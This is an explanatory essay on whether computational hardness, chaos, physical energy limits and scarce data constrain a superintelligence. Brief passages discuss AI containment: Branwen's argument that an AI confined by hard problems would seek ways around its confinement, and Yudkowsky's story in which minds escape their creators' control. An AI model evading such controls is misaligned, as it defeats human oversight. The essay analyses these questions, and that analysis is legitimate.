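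Nearly all experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Aaronson wrote that if they were the same, it would be as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. The conjecture that P and NP differ was still unproved in 2025.

Other limits do not depend on any conjecture. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. The proof adds a time limit to the halting argument. Let D be a program that reads the text of any program X, n symbols long, and runs X on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps. If X answers yes or no within that time, D gives the opposite answer, and otherwise D says no. Suppose some polynomial-time program always gave the same answers as D. We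 could add comments that do nothing to its text until 2ⁿ was greater than the number of steps it needed. D would then have enough time to finish running it and would give the opposite answer, so the two could not always agree. D always finishes, so its answers can be computed, but no polynomial-time method for computing them exists for even the most intelligent mind to find.

Unlike D, chess is a natural example. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on boards of any size, without the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves with no capture or pawn move. A contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics explained in *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?* that, as a consequence, provably no polynomial-time method can decide who wins. The theorem concerns what happens as the board grows, so it does not establish how hard ordinary chess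 is. Fraenkel also warned against blaming the difficulty of chess on its huge number of possible moves. A moderate-sized game of nim, in which players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, has more possible moves than chess, but a little binary arithmetic is enough to play it perfectly.

These proofs rule out a single mind, with a fixed speed, that finds every solvable problem obvious, but each problem could still be obvious to some mind. For any particular chessboard, a large and fast enough computer could find the answer in under five seconds, if nothing limited the size and speed of computers.

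The evidence is weaker for problems in NP. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how many steps a machine needs to determine whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. Trying every possible text takes exponential time. Gödel wrote that if a number of steps proportional to n or n² were enough, a machine could do all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. He considered it entirely possible that so few steps would be enough. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) explains that the number of steps proved necessary grows only in proportion to n, which is far fewer than most logicians believe the task requires.

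Buss's argument against Gödel's optimism assumes that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. Experience so far makes this assumption plausible, but someone who accepts Yudkowsky's claim would reject it, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

### Finding the shortest route

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. The problem is NP-hard. With n cities, the number of possible routes is

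(n − 1)! / 2,

where (n − 1)! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × (n − 1). The starting city makes no difference, and the division by two is there because each route has the same length in both directions. The table gives the time needed to check every route.

| Cities | Possible routes | At a billion routes per second | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.2 thousandths of a second | 0.2 billionths of a second |
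| 20 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years | 1 minute |
| 60 | about 7 × 10⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁶³ years | 2 × 10⁵⁷ years |

Speed alone helps little here. A machine a million times faster could handle only 24 cities in the two years that the slower machine needs for 20.

A better method helps much more. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a way to avoid checking every route. Suppose a salesman has visited a certain set of cities and is now in Paris. Only the shortest route through those cities to Paris can be part of the best overall route, so the computer can discard the others. This reduces the work to about n² × 2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps per second, 20 cities take less than a second. Sixty cities still take about 130,000 years, but the machine a million times faster would need 48 days, if it had enough memory.

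Later methods rule out large groups of routes at once and work very well on realistic maps. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, researchers have found the shortest route for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, but ingenuity has made a seemingly hopeless task routine for most practical purposes. This is good evidence for the restricted claim, at least for this problem.

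### Does worst-case hardness limit AI in practice?

Some critics of the idea of superintelligence think computational hardness would keep it from achieving much. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), an essay from an investment firm, argues that hard problems surround any AI, however smart, just as they surround people. Engineers could use such problems to confine an AI, much as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

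The technology writer Ramez Naam applied a similar argument to machines that design better machines. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of effort. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then produce a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70 percent as intelligent as the AI. In Branwen's view, this cannot be literally right, because the AI could copy itself and get 100 percent. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, while a capable AI might acquire more. And progress would not have to continue forever to matter, because it could stop at a level far above ours.

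Branwen broke the general argument into three steps and rejected each of them: that most important tasks are computationally hard, that even the best mind can therefore solve only slightly larger versions of them, and that solving slightly larger versions brings only slightly greater benefits.

One of his replies is that the worst cases may be rare. Logical puzzles with many variables are NP-hard in general, but planning software has solved one with 1.46 million variables and 141 million conditions. People who schedule flights or check computer chips seldom encounter puzzles that such software can't solve. Cryptography is different because its designers choose problems that are hard in nearly every case. The time needed to try every possible key grows exponentially with the key's length, and for long keys the search would also take a prohibitive amount of energy.

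Another reply is that an approximate answer is often enough. A delivery company loses almost nothing if its route is 0.05 percent too long. But when the problem is to find a cryptographic key or a proof, an answer with one wrong digit or one false step fails. Sometimes even a good approximation is hard to find. One example is a long list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", where the task is to satisfy as many as possible. Choosing true or false at random for each letter satisfies seven-eighths of them on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger share for every list, even when it is possible to satisfy all the conditions.

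Branwen also pointed out that a clever agent can change the problem. Warehouse owners put barcodes on the floor so that their robots do not need to navigate as well as people do. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the US National Security Agency rarely needed to break encryption mathematically. It could intercept computers in the post, exploit programming errors or obtain the keys through legal orders. This weakens Pebblebed's proposal considerably, because an AI confined by a hard problem would have a strong reason to look for a way around it. But someone has to find the alternative, and there may not be one. For example, a mathematician who wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true cannot answer an easier question instead.

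Finally, a small advantage can decide a contest. Branwen compared the chess program Komodo, with a rating of 3358 in 2016, with the best rating of the world champion Magnus Carlsen, 2882. The standard formula for chess ratings gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. It does so without playing perfectly, and without any method that would work on boards of every size. Aaronson made the same point in a passage that Branwen quoted: robots that wanted to defeat humanity would not need to solve every NP problem, only to have better rules of thumb than ours. This is a strong reply to the view that hardness would keep an AI weak. It has less to do with whether problems become easy, since a chess program can beat every human without finding chess obvious.

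Branwen concluded that complexity theory reveals little about how capable people or machines can be, except that neither is omnipotent. Even if worst-case theorems cannot prove that most important problems are hard for a superintelligence, his own side cannot conclude that those problems are easy for it.

### Why proteins fold anyway

Naam mentioned protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, far too many to try.

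Biologists and computer scientists have studied an idealized version of protein folding in which the chain of amino acids lies on a grid and each amino acid either repels water or does not. The task is to find the shape with the most contacts between water-repelling amino acids. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that this task is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, yet many real proteins fold in less than a second.

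Molecules have no special way of solving NP-hard problems. The theorem covers every possible chain, including those hardest to fold, while evolution has favored chains that fold quickly and reliably. A protein that got stuck in the wrong shape would usually be useless or harmful, and organisms that depended on it would leave fewer offspring. Some proteins do get stuck, and cells contain other molecules that help them fold. Natural proteins are therefore relatively easy cases compared with all possible chains, which helps explain how a program such as AlphaFold can predict their shapes at all.

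An NP-hardness theorem is evidence that a practical problem is beyond a superintelligence only if the hard cases actually occur. For proteins, evolution removed many of the hard cases. We can't assume the same for economics or engineering, where there may have been no selection for easy problems.

### How better concepts shorten proofs

A problem can be impractical to solve by one method but easy with the right idea. Aaronson gave the example of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. A person sees immediately that there are too many pigeons, and a program that can count needs only one comparison. Given the same problem as a long logical formula, however, many standard programs try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of holes. Logicians have proved that large classes of methods cannot avoid this exponential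 growth.

Gödel found a far more extreme effect in 1936. His speed-up theorem compares a system of axioms with a stronger one. Ordinary arithmetic, for instance, makes general statements about numbers, while second-order arithmetic also makes them about sets of numbers. Choose any function f that a computer can calculate, no matter how fast it grows. There is always a theorem, provable in both systems, for which

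shortest proof in the weaker system > f(shortest proof in the stronger system).

Gödel did not publish a proof of his theorem on the lengths of proofs. Other logicians later proved related versions, and *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own version, which measures a proof's length by its number of steps.

One example is the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If a proof that short existed, Peano arithmetic could also prove that it existed, and so prove the sentence false as well as true. So if the axioms are consistent, there is no such proof and the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence, but only at enormous length, for example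 by checking every text with fewer than a googolplex symbols. If we add one axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the short argument in this paragraph becomes a proof.

Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One concerns trees, which are branching diagrams of points and lines. In a long enough sequence of trees, where the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on, some tree must fit inside a later one. Second-order arithmetic has a short proof of this. Any proof in Peano arithmetic is at least as long as the number you get by starting with 1 and replacing the current number n with 2^n, 1,000 times in a row. After five rounds, the number already has almost 20,000 digits.

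This theorem is the best mathematical support for Yudkowsky's remark that a small step can turn something impossible into something obvious. Adding an axiom can replace a proof too long for anyone to write down with one a student can follow. But that step is not an increase in intelligence. Gödel and Friedman had human brains, and a simple program could use the same axiom if given it. The theorem is evidence that the right concepts can be immensely valuable. A more intelligent mind would presumably find more of them, but the theorem does not measure how many more.

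A mind also needs a reason to trust a new axiom. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the reason to accept its consistency as an axiom has to come from elsewhere. Frege's axioms contradicted each other, and in standard logic contradictory axioms can be used to prove any statement, true or false. Even with reliable axioms, a short proof may be hard to find. There are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 symbols, and the speed-up theorem provides no way to search them. Mathematicians, and now AI systems, find some proofs of that length by recognizing promising ideas, but no theorem guarantees that this will always work.

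No single set of axioms makes all proofs short. Each stronger system has its own version of the googolplex sentence. Any theorem has a very short proof in some system, because someone can adopt the theorem as an axiom. But every consistent system strong enough for arithmetic has some theorems whose shortest proofs are extraordinarily long compared with the theorems themselves. If there were a limit on the length of the shortest proof that could be computed from the length of the theorem, a computer could decide whether any statement was a theorem by checking every text up to that limit. Turing's methods show that no computer can do this.

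## Limits that physics sets on prediction and computation

Turing's and Gödel's theorems hold for any mind that computes, whatever its hardware. A real mind also needs instruments to measure the world and energy to compute, and the laws of physics limit both.

### Pinball and the growth of small errors

In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore predict the future with certainty. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) replies that such an intellect would need perfect measurements, which nobody can make. Its main conclusion is that even a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power could not make long-range predictions about chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially.

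Jeffrey Heninger analyzed a simplified game of pinball for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The ball rolls without friction, and the player wants it to bounce among the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two launches along parallel paths that are a tiny distance d apart. The balls hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The two directions differ by an angle of at least d/R (in radians), and reflection doubles the difference. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

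d × 2L/R = 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can any longer predict whether the ball will hit or miss the next one.

Measuring the launch five times more precisely gains only one more bounce.

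| Error at launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | about 2 |
| 0.1 millimetres | about 3 |
| 0.001 millimetres | about 6 |
| Width of an atom | about 12 |

The rules of the game are simple geometry, so a better mind would have nothing to add to them. It would still lack information about the launch.

Heninger treated an atom's width as the best possible precision because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more exact an object's position is, the less exact its velocity is. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the principle alone would allow an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and the ball would stay predictable for about 22 bounces. In practice, the vibrating atoms in the disks would probably spoil the prediction sooner. The number of predictable bounces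 is still limited, but the exact number is less certain than Heninger's calculation suggests.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is chaotic too, and its limit may be stricter. In pinball, each fivefold improvement in measurement is worth the same amount, one bounce. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969, with a simplified model of turbulence, that errors in small features of a flow can grow faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measurement then gains less time than the one before. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that errors take five days to spread through the largest weather systems, and that this time shrinks to 63 percent whenever the size of the system halves, as it does in an idealized theory of turbulence. Even with endlessly improving measurements, forecasts could never reach further than

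5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … ≈ 13.5 days.

Yudkowsky used the same kind of sum to calculate a finite date by which computing power would become infinite. Here it gives a date beyond which no one can forecast. Many meteorologists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this stricter limit.

Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), described how the butterfly effect works in the atmosphere. Tiny errors grow fastest in storm clouds, whose pattern becomes unpredictable within 6 to 12 hours. Waves in the air then spread the errors, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns.

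In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated the limit with some of the most detailed weather models. Forecasters usually count a forecast as useful while the correlation between predicted and observed departures from normal weather is at least 0.6. By that standard, the best forecasts were useful for about 10 days, up from 7 three decades earlier. The team then ran sets of forecasts whose starting conditions differed by a tenth of today's measurement errors. After 15 days, the forecasts had almost nothing in common. In one set from late December 2015, the main forecast missed a cold spell in northern Europe, and another predicted extreme cold for most of the United States, where temperatures turned out near normal.

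Zhang and colleagues estimated from simulations that a tenfold reduction in starting errors would extend weather forecasts by up to five days. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the experiments behind this estimate, and the team defended them in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020).

### What AI has added to forecasts

In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from an AI model, AIFS, alongside those from its physics-based model, IFS. AIFS learned from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reported that AIFS's medium-range errors were typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of IFS, and that its rain and snow forecasts were as accurate as IFS forecasts made half a day to a day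 later. AIFS predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than IFS but their strength worse. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), a revised version was as accurate as IFS forecasts made 12 to 24 hours later.

Other forecasters have had similar results. An AI system at the US weather agency NOAA extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours in early tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a hybrid that nudges the physics-based model toward an AI forecast. It extended useful forecasts by up to about a day and a half in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours elsewhere.

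AIFS starts from the same estimate of the current weather as IFS, so its advantage comes from making better use of the same measurements. This modestly supports the restricted claim, since forecasters were partly limited by their methods. But a gain of about a day on top of ten leaves the forecasts well inside the two-week limit, so it does not test whether the limit exists.

### Could useful forecasts reach a month?

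*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the limit. The researchers used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to reforecast the weather of 2020 from 732 starting times. For each forecast, they repeatedly compared the result with the weather that had occurred, traced the error back through the model, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce it. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent. In 61 cases that the researchers adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days.

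Vonich and Hakim argued that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable on large scales, because if tiny errors always ruined forecasts within two weeks, no starting conditions should have produced an accurate forecast for the fourth week.

But Vonich and Hakim found those conditions by using the weather they were trying to predict. An adjustment chosen this way can correct a mistake in the measurements or compensate for one in the model. To separate the two effects, they gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei. Its error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Some of the difference came from translating the data between the models, but much of the gain was probably specific to GraphCast. An AI model can evidently come to depend on the usual errors in its starting data. At ECMWF, a more accurate estimate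 of the current weather made AIFS forecasts significantly worse until engineers retrained the model, according to an ECMWF (2026) presentation.

GraphCast may not represent the butterfly effect at all. Selz and Craig started six AI models, including GraphCast, from almost identical conditions and compared the growth of the differences with that in a physics-based simulation. None of the six reproduced the simulation's growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise and in some cases disappeared when the researchers ran the model on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four newer models, built to produce a range of possible forecasts, also had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors.

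Vonich and Hakim suggested that the AI models might be right, and that small errors may hardly affect large weather patterns. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained AI models on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, where they could confirm that the butterfly effect exists. Models given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, made good forecasts and showed no butterfly effect. Models given the full data showed rapid error growth, much like the actual butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days.

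Hassanzadeh and colleagues concluded that AI models learn the average influence of small-scale weather on large-scale weather without reproducing the fast-growing errors that small-scale weather causes. This would explain why they forecast so well. It also means that an AI model can lack the butterfly effect even when the system it learned from has it, so GraphCast's behaviour cannot show whether the real atmosphere has a two-week limit.

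Even if no strict limit exists, long forecasts would remain extremely difficult. In GraphCast, small differences between two runs double about once a day, so each extra day of forecast would require halving the errors in the starting conditions, and ten extra days would require making them about a thousand times smaller. Vonich and Hakim acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to find their improved starting conditions in real time. A more intelligent forecaster might get some of the needed precision from existing observations, but the rest would have to come from better instruments.

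### The energy needed to try every key

Physics also limits computation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces heat. A bit of memory that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one, so the memory becomes more orderly. By the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot decrease, so the surroundings must absorb heat of at least

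E = kT ln 2

per bit. Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested this with a one-bit memory, a microscopic bead that a laser held in one of two positions. The slower they erased it, the closer the heat came to Landauer's minimum.

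The amount is tiny, but some searches would require an enormous number of erasures. A 256-bit encryption key is one of 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possibilities. Suppose a computer at room temperature tries all of them and erases just one bit per key, far fewer than a real computer would. It needs

1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so it would take roughly 3 × 10²² years to supply this energy, or two trillion times the age of the universe. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvins, close to the temperature of deep space, would reduce the energy needed only a hundredfold. Shortening the key would reduce it far more. On the same assumptions, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10¹⁸ joules, which the world's power stations generate in a little over three days.

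Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid nearly all erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can keep a record of its steps, copy out the answer and then run backwards until the record is blank again. A key search on such a reversible computer would have no fixed minimum energy per key. But the machine would have to run slowly to save energy, and correcting its errors would still require some erasure. The search would also take at least 10⁷⁷ steps. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, whatever its design. Even at that speed, the search would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ years.

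A quantum computer could reduce the number of steps. Lov Grover's quantum search, discovered in 1996, needs only about the square root of the number of possibilities, which for a 256-bit key is around 3 × 10³⁸ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would still take about 10²² years. A million quantum computers sharing the work would finish only a thousand times sooner. Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum method can do substantially better than Grover's if it can learn about the key only by testing keys.

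A mind that understands a cipher may not need to try every key. If someone encrypts a page of English by replacing each letter with another, there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. A patient schoolchild can still solve it by guessing that the most common symbol stands for E and working from there. Nobody has published a practical shortcut of this kind for AES-256, the standard 256-bit cipher, or proved that none exists.

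No shortcut can exist for breaking one cipher, the one-time pad. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never reuses it. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from it except the length. Even a superintelligence could read the message only by getting information elsewhere, for example by stealing the key.

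### Steering instead of predicting

Chaos makes some predictions impossible, but people seldom want a prediction for its own sake. Without one, a capable agent can still keep correcting a system, redesign it, or choose a plan that works whatever happens. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled that, around 1950, von Neumann hoped computers would let people predict stable atmospheric processes and control unstable ones.

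Professional pinball players already do something like this. Heninger noted that they avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. Steering would also work among the disks if the rules allowed it. Suppose a machine could measure the ball's course before every bounce and nudge it to within 0.1 millimetres of the right path. Each bounce would increase the error to about 0.5 millimetres, the machine would reduce it to 0.1 again, and the ball could stay among the disks indefinitely. The machine would not have to predict the ball's course 12 bounces ahead, but it would need fresh measurements, at least log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per bounce by a theorem of control theory, and it would have to act on them before the next bounce.

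Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer, because a small push has large effects later. In the 1980s NASA sent a spacecraft, ISEE-3, past the Moon several times and on to a comet using only small amounts of fuel. This worked because errors in its path grew slowly enough for engineers to measure and correct them. A player who cannot touch the ball after launch cannot make such corrections, so Heninger's argument holds for that version of the game.

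The most successful approach to weather is to make plans that do not depend on its details. Engineers build a bridge to withstand the strongest wind they expect in a century, and farmers store grain for bad years. Both rely on averages and frequencies, which are fairly predictable much further ahead than individual storms are. Heninger and Johnson accepted that a superintelligence might be better than people at such statistics, but noted that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably. A good reply on behalf of the restricted claim is that people can get many of the things they want from a long-range forecast, such as dry houses and reliable harvests, without one.

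Controlling the weather is much harder. In simulations in the early 2000s, the atmospheric scientist Ross Hoffman and his colleagues found small changes in temperature and wind that would have steered a 1992 hurricane away from the Hawaiian island of Kauai. But they knew the state of their simulated atmosphere exactly and could alter it wherever they liked. From 1962 to 1983, the US government tried to weaken real hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into their clouds, in a program called Project Stormfury. The researchers eventually found that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for the method to work, and that untreated storms often changed in the same way as treated ones.

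A single small push might decide whether a storm forms two weeks later, but choosing the right push would require a forecast that chaos rules out. A controller would instead have to keep measuring and correcting the weather, using instruments and some means of heating or cooling the air across much of the planet. At the scale of individual storm clouds, it would have to do this several times a day. Greater intelligence might find a cheaper design, but the main shortage would probably be of equipment and energy, which counts against the claim that intelligence is the bottleneck here.

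Control can also fail because someone else opposes it. Two governments may want rain from the same clouds, and an opponent can make their decisions unpredictable by tossing a coin. Heninger and Johnson suggested that chaos in the brain might make some human behaviour unpredictable and people harder to manipulate. However, individual neurons can behave chaotically without the whole brain doing so.

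Sometimes the prediction itself is the goal, and a plan that works whatever happens is no substitute. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's present position would make it impossible to say where on its orbit the Earth will be in a little over 100 million years.

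## How much can be learned from little data

Astronomers cannot predict where the Earth will be in 100 million years because their measurements are not precise enough, and thinking harder would not improve the measurements. Critics of Yudkowsky's 1996 claim believe that a lack of data limits much of science in the same way. The claim's defenders reply that people use only a small part of the information in the data they already have.

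### "Thinkism" and the alien message

In *Thinkism*, Kelly argued in late 2008 that not much would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that a mind can solve problems just by thinking cleverly enough. He wrote that no mind could find out how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature, or achieve working fusion in a day by studying past nuclear experiments. The missing facts have to come from new experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, but not that it would make discoveries instant.

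Reading alone sometimes produces a new idea. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others found that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, but doctors still had to test it. A small clinical trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

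Existing data can also save years of waiting. Kjetil Bjornevik and colleagues (2022) studied whether the Epstein-Barr virus leads to multiple sclerosis, a question that might have required following healthy people for decades. They instead used blood samples from more than ten million people, which the US military had stored over 20 years, and found that the risk of the disease rose 32-fold after infection. This counts against Kelly's view that biology always has to wait for its results, although someone had to collect the samples first.

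*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives examples of discoveries that came long after people had everything they needed, such as the hot-air balloon. The ancient Egyptians had the materials to make one, but the first balloon to carry people flew in 1783. The essay also describes a study in which half the participants recognized Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. Picking one face out of 10,000 familiar ones takes at most 14 bits, so 168 bits can be enough for someone who already knows what Napoleon looked like. Someone who had never seen him could not work out his features from those 42 pixels.

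Yudkowsky had made the case for thinking a few months before Kelly's essay, in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and astronomers read the changes as ones and zeros. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. People in the story have an average IQ of 140, and they spend the years between pictures looking for patterns. By the third picture they have a good, though incomplete, theory of the physics of the senders' universe. They eventually trick the senders and escape their control, which takes three days of the senders' time and half a billion years of their own.

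The senders stand for us, and the people who decode the message stand for a fast AI. Yudkowsky's moral was that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

But the decoders in the story also knew the mathematics and physics that their ancestors had developed through centuries of experiments, in addition to having time and intelligence. Like the people who recognized Napoleon, they combined a little new data with a lot of existing knowledge.

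### What makes an observation informative

An observation helps someone choose between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if A is true) / P(observation if B is true).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a doctor considers diseases A and B equally likely. Eighty percent of people with A get a rash, compared with 10 percent of people with B. If the patient has a rash, the ratio is 8, so the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of A. If both diseases cause a fever in 90 percent of cases, the ratio for a fever is 1, so a fever doesn't change the odds. No doctor, however intelligent, can tell from the fever alone which of the two diseases the patient has.

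A better doctor might still learn more from the same patient. She might think of a third disease that fits the symptoms better, or know that the fever comes at night in A and in the morning in B. In the second case, she makes an old observation useful by noticing a detail for which the ratio is not 1.

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky accepted that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. But he argued that people are nowhere near these limits. The first picture in the story contains over four million bits, while 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of a million hypotheses. However, most of the bits in a picture are irrelevant to any particular question, so their number is a poor guide to what anyone can learn.

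Amodei gave particle physics as an example of a field short of data. He wrote that physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Many of these theories add particles too heavy for today's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, to produce. For the collisions it can produce, such theories predict almost the same results as the standard theory, so the likelihood ratios are close to 1. Amodei doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Under current plans for a 91-kilometre ring near Geneva, proton collisions would not begin until the 2070s.

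Kelly went further and wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a collider. But physicists have learned new things without one. In 1931 Paul Dirac used an equation he had found three years earlier to predict a particle with the mass of an electron and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson discovered it the next year among particles from space.

Physicists can also use theory to work out where to look. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker calculated that the usual equations would give some collisions a probability above 100 percent if the Higgs boson, a particle that the standard theory predicted, were more than about a thousand times as heavy as a proton. Physicists could therefore be confident that they would find either the Higgs boson or something else new at the Large Hadron Collider, and they found the Higgs boson there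 in 2012. They have no comparable guarantee of finding something new with the next collider.

### An example with ten experiments

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses is true, and that each experiment gives a reliable yes or no. The best experiment divides the remaining hypotheses in half. Nine answers can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 hypotheses, and ten can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so researchers need at least ten answers to be sure of finding the right one.

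Ten experiments of six weeks each take 60 weeks if they are run one after another. If the researchers can design all ten in advance, they can run them together and finish in six weeks. For example, they could number the hypotheses from 0 to 999 in binary and use each experiment to determine one digit of the correct hypothesis's number. If existing knowledge has already ruled out all but eight hypotheses, three experiments are enough, because 2³ = 8.

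| Approach | Answers needed | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each hypothesis separately | up to 999 | up to 115 years | 6 weeks |
| Halve the field each time | 10 | 60 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Use existing data first, then halve | 3 | 18 weeks | 6 weeks |

Choosing better experiments moves researchers from the first row to the second, and making better use of existing data moves them to the third. Intelligence could plausibly improve both, and these steps greatly reduce the data needed. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover, and that is possible in this example.

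But once researchers are in the situation described in the third row, even a perfect mind cannot do better if the existing data fit all eight hypotheses equally well. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, however intelligent the reader is, and faster thinking does not shorten the six weeks.

In practice, there may be no experiment that divides the hypotheses in half, and results may be unreliable. An answer that is wrong one time in ten carries only about 0.53 bits, so researchers would need at least 19 such answers instead of ten. But many instruments give much more than a yes or no. A DNA sequencer can produce billions of letters in one run, and a single experiment with 1,000 clearly different outcomes could settle the question.

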